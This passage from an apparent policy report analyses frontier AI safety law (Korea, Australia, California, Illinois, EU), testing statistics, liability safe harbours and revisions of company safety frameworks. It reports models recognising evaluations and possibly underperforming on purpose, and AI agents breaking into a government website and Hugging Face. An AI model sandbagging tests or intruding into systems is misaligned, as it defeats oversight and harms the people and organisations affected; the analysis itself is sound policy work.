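IAPP's main criticism is still correct. Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so it will cover far fewer models. In September 2025, the Korean government knew of no model in Korea or abroad that met the threshold, though it expected some to appear, according to The Asia Business Daily. When the Act took effect in January, the government still believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Companies have trained larger models since then, so some may well meet the criteria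 now.

South Korean officials described the safety duty as a world first. That is true only if the EU is excluded, because Article 55 of its AI Act had applied since August 2025.

### What Korean developers must do

The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of these steps to the minister of science and ICT (information and communication technology). Cooley (2026) adds that developers may have to take measures to protect users.

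The Act doesn't name the capabilities to test for or set a level of risk that would prevent a release. Documents ranking below the decree are supposed to add detail. Baker Botts, describing the drafts, says a notice on safety would specify what developers should document, when they should file it and how they should manage risks. Non-binding guidelines would supply checklists, examples and forms. The Act also gives a legal basis to Korea's AI Safety Institute, which oversees safety assessments.

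South Korea's duty to report is stronger than the American ones in that the ministry receives the results of the safety work itself, rather than just summaries. How useful these results are will depend on how much detail the ministry demands, because a developer could presumably describe a weak test in a few lines.

News coverage of the Act is mostly about a different class, "high-impact AI", which includes systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Developers and users of these systems have separate duties, including making an effort to assess the effects on fundamental rights. An assessment of whether a lending system discriminates against older applicants wouldn't reveal whether the underlying model can write malware. A system can belong to both classes, and then both sets of duties apply.

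The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally, because it defines the businesses it covers partly by whether they "provide" AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned about this wording at a seminar in Seoul in November. Kang said it leaves room for a bank to build its own model for assessing loan applications and then argue that it provides loans rather than AI. Kang's example concerned high-impact AI, but a frontier developer might try the same argument about a powerful model that only its own researchers use.

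### A small fine and a long grace period

The science minister can inspect companies and order them to correct a violation or suspend the activity, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. But the government has promised not to investigate or punish companies during a grace period of at least one year, so enforcement can't start before late January 2027. The government may extend the period if international standards or market conditions change. During the grace period, it offers advice through a support desk.

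After the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The Korea Herald reported that companies face it only if they ignore a corrective order. The maximum is about 0.0001% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. California's maximum for a single violation is almost 50 times as high. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement would exceed the Korean maximum after three weeks.

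The power to order a suspension could matter much more than the fine, because a large developer would lose far more than $20,300 if it had to withdraw its model from Korea. But if the only penalty for ignoring the order is the same small fine, the ministry would rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government and its Korean customers.

Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea to receive the ministry's orders if they have at least 1 trillion won ($681 million) in global revenue, 10 billion won in Korean sales or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

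Korea has already revised its rules once but, judging by its published summaries, did not make the safety duty stricter. The decree amendments that the ministry proposed in May 2026 covered matters such as public procurement and people who have difficulty using AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). In November, 김 still gave the compute threshold as 10^26.

### Japan, Britain, Vietnam and Australia

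Japan chose not to require developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies, but the Act sets no penalties. A developer in Japan may still test its models because of its own policies or because it sells them in Europe.

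The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later it hadn't introduced a bill to do so, so the AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with their developers.

Vietnam's AI law, which its National Assembly passed in December 2025, sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk ones. Like Korea's high-impact class, this requirement is mainly aimed at systems that could harm people in a particular use, such as health care. It isn't designed to find out whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack.

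Australia may go further than any of these countries. In November 2026, its government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, under the supervision of a new regulator. OpenAI had told the government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government later concluded that it hadn't received enough information about the incident. Kim reported that the duties would apply to frontier companies that want to do business in Australia, but the government has not decided the exact criteria or the starting date.

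The most important detail for testing is what "independent evaluation" will mean. If an outsider only has to check a company's documents, the requirement will be close to Illinois's audit, but if the outsider has to test the model with its safeguards removed, Australia would legally require what the EU has so far left to a voluntary code.

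## When an assessment is good enough in law, and what it does for liability

Someone has to decide how much testing is enough, even when an independent evaluator does the work. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a practice network. The testers give the model no hacking tools, it fails in all 60 attempts, and the developer releases the model. Whether this test was good enough depends on which body of law applies.

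### One test under three legal standards

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides whether a test meets that standard. The Commission can read the developer's technical file, compare the test with published research, and run the model itself with proper tools. A test of hacking ability that gave the model no tools would probably fall short, and the Commission could fine the developer even if the model later proved harmless. The developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice.

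In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general brings the case and a judge decides it, mostly by comparing the test records with the developer's own framework. A developer that tested without standard hacking tools would breach a promise to use them, but probably not a promise to run "suitable tests".

Negligence law applies whether or not a developer has made any promises. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. SB 1047 would have written a similar duty of reasonable care into AI law. In a negligence case, a judge or jury hears expert witnesses, reads internal documents and considers what other developers do. Following common practice helps a developer's case but doesn't settle it, because a whole industry can be careless.

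American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a better test would have cost $200,000 and reduced the chance of a $50 million attack on a hospital by one percentage point:

Expected harm avoided: 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

On these invented figures, skipping the test looks careless. But the hospital can win only if the attack happened and running the test would have changed the outcome. If a model causes no harm, a careless assessment of it can still breach EU law, but it gives nobody a negligence claim.

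| Standard | Who decides | Main evidence | Does the careless test breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art (EU) | Commission, then the Court of Justice | Technical file, research, the Commission's own tests | Probably |
| Developer's own framework (US states) | Attorney general sues, judge decides | Framework, test records and, in Illinois, the audit report | Only if the framework promised more |
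| Reasonable care (negligence) | Judge or jury, after an injury | Experts, internal documents, industry practice | Quite possibly, but the developer pays only if the carelessness caused the injury |

### What 60 failures prove

The developer in the example might report that its model "never succeeded" at the task. That would be true, but it wouldn't mean that the model can't succeed. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

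(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of attempts. Here it gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, so the test is compatible with a model that succeeds about once in every 20 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | 50 |
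| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |

The right number of test attempts depends on the harm. An upper bound of 5% on the model's success rate may be fine for a minor nuisance, but it's much too high for a task such as disabling a hospital's network, which a criminal can easily attempt thousands of times. Neither Article 55 nor any US state law specifies how many attempts a developer needs. The EU Code requires enough tasks for a rigorous result but leaves the number to the developer.

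Instead of setting a number of attempts, a legal rule could require developers to show that a model's success rate is below a limit. For example, it could require 95% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at a listed task. A developer whose model never succeeded would then need about 300 attempts, and one whose model succeeded once would need more. Choosing the tasks would be the hard part, because even 3,000 failures at one task reveal little about the model's ability to do a different one.

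### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

The calculation accounts only for chance, so the upper bound applies only to the conditions the testers used. If the model failed because it had no hacking tools, it might fail another 3,000 times for the same reason and then succeed as soon as a criminal supplied the tools.

Recent assessments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers recorded some results based on five attempts. A model that fails a task in all five attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 45%, at 95% confidence. The British tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 also suggested that a model's safeguards can hide dangerous behaviour from testers.

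The other difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues studied whether models can recognise tests. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

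A model can recognise a test without deliberately underperforming on it, and a low score alone can't show whether it did so. Signatories of the EU Code must try to rule out deliberate underperformance, but the US state laws don't require this. In a negligence case, the published research would make it harder for a developer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen that a model might underperform on purpose.

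### The missing technical standards

Technical standards could turn phrases such as "state of the art" into instructions a tester can follow. But the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, and even that work is late, so developers of general-purpose models still have no harmonised standard.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have made more progress on management standards than on measurement standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how to organise its risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify such management systems. Both are voluntary. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 can show that a company has a process for assessing risks, but not that its hacking test included the right tools or enough attempts.

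In the United States, NIST's guidance deals more directly with the tests themselves. NIST published a second draft on managing the misuse of powerful models in January 2025, and CAISI followed with a draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. These drafts are also voluntary, but if a developer promises in its framework to follow one of them, a state attorney general has a specific promise to enforce.

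Industry groups have cited the lack of standards in arguing against audit laws. CalChamber and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Business Software Alliance warned that California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

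An auditor without standards has little to measure against, but these standards may take years to finish, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. California's AB 1405 takes a modest approach. When auditors register, they must submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

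In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator should publish an opinion on how rigorous a developer's risk report is and say where it disagrees with the developer's risk estimate. Experts could then criticise weak tests before a standard is finished, although another expert might reasonably judge the same test differently.

### Test results as evidence in a lawsuit

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to encrypt a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. Test results could help either side.

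Company B, the invented developer with the vague framework, had tested its model on a public benchmark without giving it tools, and the model had solved 60% of the tasks. The hospital would use the score to argue that Company B knew its model was good at hacking, and the minutes of the managers' meeting to argue that the managers released it without outside testing or any clear reason to think it was safe. Company B's compliance with its framework might satisfy California's attorney general, but it wouldn't be enough to defeat the hospital's claim.

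Company A had promised 50 attempts per task but made only 20. The hospital could argue that the promise shows Company A considered 50 attempts necessary. This is a little unfair, because Company A's ambitious promise has become evidence against it even though it tested more carefully than Company B.

Negligence law doesn't require a developer to prevent every attack, so good tests can protect it from liability. Suppose the developer had tested its model with strong tools and thousands of attempts, hired outside evaluators and fixed the weaknesses they found. If the gang then used a method that no expert had anticipated, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

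Causation may be the hospital's biggest problem. The hospital would have to show that a better test would probably have revealed the danger, that the developer would have responded with a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped this gang. The developer might reply that the gang could have used a competitor's model. The hospital would need good access to the developer's records to answer this.

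Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a developer can't avoid liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The hospital would still have to prove the other parts of its case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the bill was a response to concerns that existing law might not deal well with the unusual risks of AI.

### How California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour

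A safe harbour is a rule that limits a developer's liability if the developer meets stated conditions. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered a very broad one. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would have submitted its own plan for assessing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The attorney general could have rejected a plan but not modified it.

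Certification would have provided an affirmative defence, meaning a defendant could have avoided liability by proving that the model or application was certified when the injury occurred. The defence would have covered personal injury and property damage, and only intentional misconduct would have defeated it. It would also have protected companies that used a certified product. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

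The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. That gave it an obvious interest in making certificates valuable.

In response to these objections, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. This was a substantial concession, because the injured person in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and contrary evidence could overcome the presumption. The presumption would mainly have helped a developer against someone who had little evidence.

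The January 2026 version dropped the presumption, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. That version would have created a state commission on AI safety. By the summer, the commission's tasks included writing minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards". CalChamber objected that the commission's seven members couldn't have the expertise to judge tests in every field, including health care, finance and cybersecurity. The final law does not include the commission.

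| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption of due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 forward by about a year, according to Mondaq.

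An organisation that applies must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency considers the applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. The law doesn't itself set a pass mark or a minimum number of attempts, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

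As Mondaq notes, an audit "can help mitigate" liability, but this shouldn't reassure developers too much. The law treats "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard as relevant, which isn't the same as requiring a good result. Even if an audit showed that Company B followed its weak framework perfectly, the hospital's expert could still explain why the framework was inadequate. Under SB 813, failing to comply with one of these standards also doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

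### The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, was introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025. A developer that makes the required disclosures would be immune from civil liability for errors its AI makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. For example, a patient might be unable to sue the developer if a doctor relied on a wrong dose that the model had suggested.

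To qualify for the immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the model's known weaknesses. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

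The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness. A developer that missed the deadline would lose the immunity only if the missing update caused a later harm.

The bill requires a developer to describe its evaluations at least as rigorously as its peers do. That doesn't quite require rigorous testing, because a developer could describe a poor test in detail. Comparison with peers wouldn't help much either if the whole industry tested badly.

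The immunity has little to do with dangerous capabilities. A terrorist who gets a working recipe for nerve gas isn't a licensed professional serving a client, and a correct recipe isn't the false or misleading output that the bill mainly treats as an error. Senator Cynthia Lummis fairly said in her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

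The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have gone much further by protecting a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through weapons or a model's autonomous crimes. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report. It would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

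Oddly, this shield would have protected developers only when the harm was large enough. If a biological attack killed 100 people, the developer could have been immune, but if it killed 99 and injured nobody else, the developer could still have been liable. The largest disasters would also cost a developer the most, so the bill would have removed the incentive to take care where it should be strongest.

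The bill set a low standard for testing. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the testing procedures, so Company B might well have qualified. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU Code's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal option would have brought in outside testers, but the protection didn't depend on what they found.

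Camryn Cutinello, reporting on a hearing about SB 3444, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. OpenAI said it supported "approaches like this", which it said focused on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems (Quartz, 2026). The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). That month, legislators instead passed the audit law, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

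### Should good testing limit liability?

Supporters of safe harbours want to reward developers for accepting outside checks that the law doesn't require. Academics and civil society experts who backed the original SB 813 argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies. They believed that independent experts could update the requirements faster, and that legal certainty would encourage developers to meet them.

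Safe harbours that protect developers who find and fix problems could also encourage more thorough testing. A developer that runs 3,000 attempts and finds three successes has created a document that a future plaintiff can use, while one that runs 60 and finds none has not. Negligence law is supposed to deal with this by treating inadequate testing as careless, but a company's lawyers may still prefer not to create the document.

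SB 3444's safe harbour was badly designed. It would have excluded reckless developers, which normally means those that knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that ran only weak tests would have known less about its model's risks, so its recklessness could have been harder to prove. A better safe harbour would require specific tests and a reasonable response to their results.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity for certified developers would encourage a "check-the-box" approach, because they would have little financial reason to keep looking for new risks. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients could lower their standards. If a certified model caused a disaster, the victims would bear losses that the developer could have prevented.

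The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, objected that a court can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, and give less weight to a poor standard. Developers would reply that they want a safe harbour because a jury's view is hard to predict.

The public may not support liability exemptions for AI companies. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said that 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed them, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because the project opposed SB 3444, and a question about exempting companies would probably get less support than one about rewarding good safety tests.

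For now, the courts' approach seems better than immunity. A model that fails a task in all 60 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 5%, and there are hardly any agreed standards for elicitation. A certificate based on such tests can be useful evidence, but it is a poor reason to stop a court from looking further. The case for a safe harbour would be stronger if a public body set demanding tests and a developer lost its protection when new evidence undermined the results.

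Some proposals in Congress would increase developers' exposure to liability. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House Democrat has separately proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If it displaced state negligence claims too, and injured people could not enforce the new duty themselves, they could end up with fewer rights than they have now.

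## What developers publish, file and keep confidential

A hospital that sues a developer can ask the court to order the developer to hand over its test records. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer must publish or file. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, and several companies have rewritten theirs.

### What the compliance frameworks promise

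Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It now has two main safety policies: the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other laws, and the older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it describes as voluntary.

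OpenAI has divided its policies in a similar way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its statutory framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. The division matters because SB 53 lets California penalise a company for breaking a promise in its statutory framework, but not for breaking one that appears only in a voluntary policy.

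OpenAI's thresholds are fairly concrete. In its top tier for cyber risk, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk, a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The 2021 baseline is a good choice because OpenAI can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that today's chatbots already provide the same help.

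OpenAI's public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI thinks companies may address this risk better by monitoring models after release. But the EU Code requires tiers for it, so OpenAI must include them in the fuller version it gives the AI Office.

OpenAI's promises about the tests themselves are much looser. Its models go through a set of evaluations before release, but the framework doesn't give a number of attempts or a pass mark. OpenAI "may" run lighter tests from time to time, and it "may" ask outside experts for help. Because "may" doesn't commit OpenAI to doing either, California's attorney general would have nothing to enforce if it used no outside experts, though the EU Code would still require them in most cases.

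The wording on internal use is also narrow. OpenAI applies its assessment process to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight, while SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in general. The vagueness matters because, as Narayan notes, most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were instances of an internal research model.

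OpenAI commits to treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A company that applied this approach consistently wouldn't accept 60 failed attempts by a model without hacking tools as proof that the model is safe.

xAI used to have some of the most exact thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. They also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Outsiders could check the MASK result, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Like China's refusal tests, these thresholds measured how a model normally behaves and not what it can do.

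xAI kept the honesty threshold in its first framework for SB 53, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general promise to decide whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. The new version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), follows the EU Code more closely, but this promise is harder for an outsider to check.

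Meta has also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and Google has changed one of its thresholds. Meta previously said it would not release a model with "high" risk. Since April 2026 it has allowed release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level and there is strong evidence that they withstand attacks. The change is defensible, since a dangerous capability may do little harm behind good safeguards, but it makes release depend on how well Meta tests the safeguards. Google's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Google removed that figure in 2025, and the threshold now refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates".

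A model's test results appear in its transparency report. OpenAI treats this report and the EU's Model Report as the same document, although California requires its report to be public and the full EU report goes only to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish system cards. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so it can be both a legal filing and the company's presentation of a new product.

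### What studies of the frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

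The study scored what companies promised, not whether they complied with SB 53 or the EU Code. A company that scored 8% might comply with SB 53, because the Act requires it to cover ten subjects but not to handle them as well as an airline handles safety. A company that tested carefully but wrote a vague framework would have scored poorly. Most of the 2026 frameworks came out after the study, but the newer ones have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

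In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers, covering 710 commitments in twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn about it.

Companies had published some explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's explanation revealed | Changes | Share |
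|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general subject, or the change without its direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Microsoft's changelog only partly explains a change to the company's framework. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now does so at least every twelve. In the changelog, the company wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" to match regulatory obligations, but not that the reviews had become less frequent. SB 53 requires a review only once a year, so Microsoft seems to have lowered its voluntary standard to match the legal minimum.

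Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about half if the 173 new commitments are also included.

Companies also failed to properly identify 70% of weaker commitments, compared with 52% of stronger ones. However, the shares of changes they didn't mention at all were similar (33% and 30%). The evidence that companies hide bad news is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests.

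The study has other limitations. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's own policies, and only Zhu coded the changes independently of the models. At least half of the eight revisions either predate SB 53 or concern a policy that the company considers voluntary. The numbers are good evidence that readers can't rely on changelogs, but they don't measure how often companies break the law.

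### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP with version 3.0. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to pause training if a new model was becoming as capable as one that required stronger security, and to resume only once that security was in place.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development or release only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

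Anthropic had already weakened the pledge once. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In October 2024, it promised instead to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, for example with temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog.

In 2026 Anthropic was more open about the pledge. It said it wanted commitments one company could realistically keep, while identifying the risks the whole industry needed to address. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful competitors may overtake it. But a promise that ends when a competitor catches up offers little protection when competitors are close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse course on RSP 3.0.

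The announcement was long, but it didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted. For example, it left out that Anthropic had dropped a promise to maintain a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to justify any of this, because the RSP isn't its statutory framework. The attorney general could argue that the RSP also meets the Act's definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the Act requires a company to have "a" framework, and Anthropic has designated another document as its framework. Making every voluntary policy binding would also give companies a good reason to stop writing them.

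Anthropic changed its statutory framework six days later, on 2 March. According to the changelog, the company revised the risk tiers for all four categories to align them with its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". If this was a material modification, which seems likely, SB 53 gave Anthropic until 1 April to publish the new version and a justification.

That one line in the changelog may have satisfied the Act, which sets no minimum standard for a justification. But readers can't tell from it whether the tiers became stricter or weaker. Anthropic has also removed the earlier versions from its website, so anyone who didn't save a copy can't compare them. SB 53 requires a company to publish its modified framework, but not to keep the old one online or list what changed.

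The company's justification doesn't have to be good either, so "our competitors do less" would count. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements about voluntary policies, so the attorney general could sue Anthropic if it falsely claimed to be following the RSP.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy showing every edit would also meet this requirement. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most RSP revisions, though not for version 3.0, so complying should take little extra work. New York's DIGIT could probably require a list under its power to consider additional publication requirements, but California would need to amend its law.

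Such a duty would also help with changes that companies don't announce. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The old text covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones, but Meta deleted the words "match or". SB 53 wasn't yet in force. It was by June 2026, when xAI revised its framework, and Zhu found no published explanation for that revision.

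### Who can see what

Companies can redact the documents they publish under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The text in AGORA requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the redacted information for five years. Companies do not need an official's approval to redact, and no official automatically receives the full version, although the attorney general could probably demand it in an investigation.

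The five-year rule covers only the information that a company removed from a published document. If Company B, the invented developer with the weak test, blacks out its model's score in a transparency report, it must keep the score for five years. But this rule doesn't require it to keep the test logs needed to verify the score.

Omission may be a bigger problem than redaction. The state laws require only summaries of assessments, so a developer can write that its model "performed within acceptable limits" and leave out the score, without having any redaction to justify. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no marked redactions but omits the scores that indicate when a model may have reached a higher tier.

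| Document | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | Who else can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and transparency report | Published version, possibly redacted | The same version | Anyone |
| California: summary of internal-use risks | Nothing | The summary | No express power to share it |
| California: critical safety incident report | Anonymised totals | The report | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
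| New York: summary of internal-use risks | Nothing | The summary | Other government bodies |
| Illinois: audit report | Summary and redacted copy | Redacted copy, possibly more on request | Anyone, for the published versions |
| EU Code: framework and Model Report | Summary in some cases | Nearly everything | Experts working for the Commission, under confidentiality rules |

California's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports on incidents and internal use, or to reports from whistleblowers. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use. From 2027 the office must send the Legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Despite the anonymity, readers may still be able to guess which company had a serious incident, because so few build these models.

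These rules complicate Narayan's proposal for states to share confidential reports. California's Act lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports but, unlike New York's, doesn't mention sharing the internal-use summaries. It also refers to "appropriate state agencies", which may mean only Californian ones. New York might therefore be able to send California a summary and get nothing equivalent back.

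California would also need to make sure it could keep New York's summaries confidential. Its public-records exemption covers internal-use reports that companies file under SB 53, not summaries filed under New York law. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might protect the summaries, but the states would be wise to settle this before they exchange anything.

In the EU, developers disclose much more to the regulator but less to the public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect confidential information such as trade secrets and source code. Commission officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. A journalist can request a Model Report under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect the company's commercial interests, unless there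 is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Signatories of the Code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could argue that the public doesn't need a summary because the AI Office already has the full report.

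### How much secrecy is necessary

Some secrecy is justified. The full report on a biology test might include a method for making a pathogen or the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. The development plans that companies give the AI Office would be very useful to competitors.

But outsiders can often judge a test from basic facts about how the testers ran it, without any of this information. If Company B disclosed that its model had no hacking tools during the test, readers would know that the test was weak without criminals learning anything useful about hacking.

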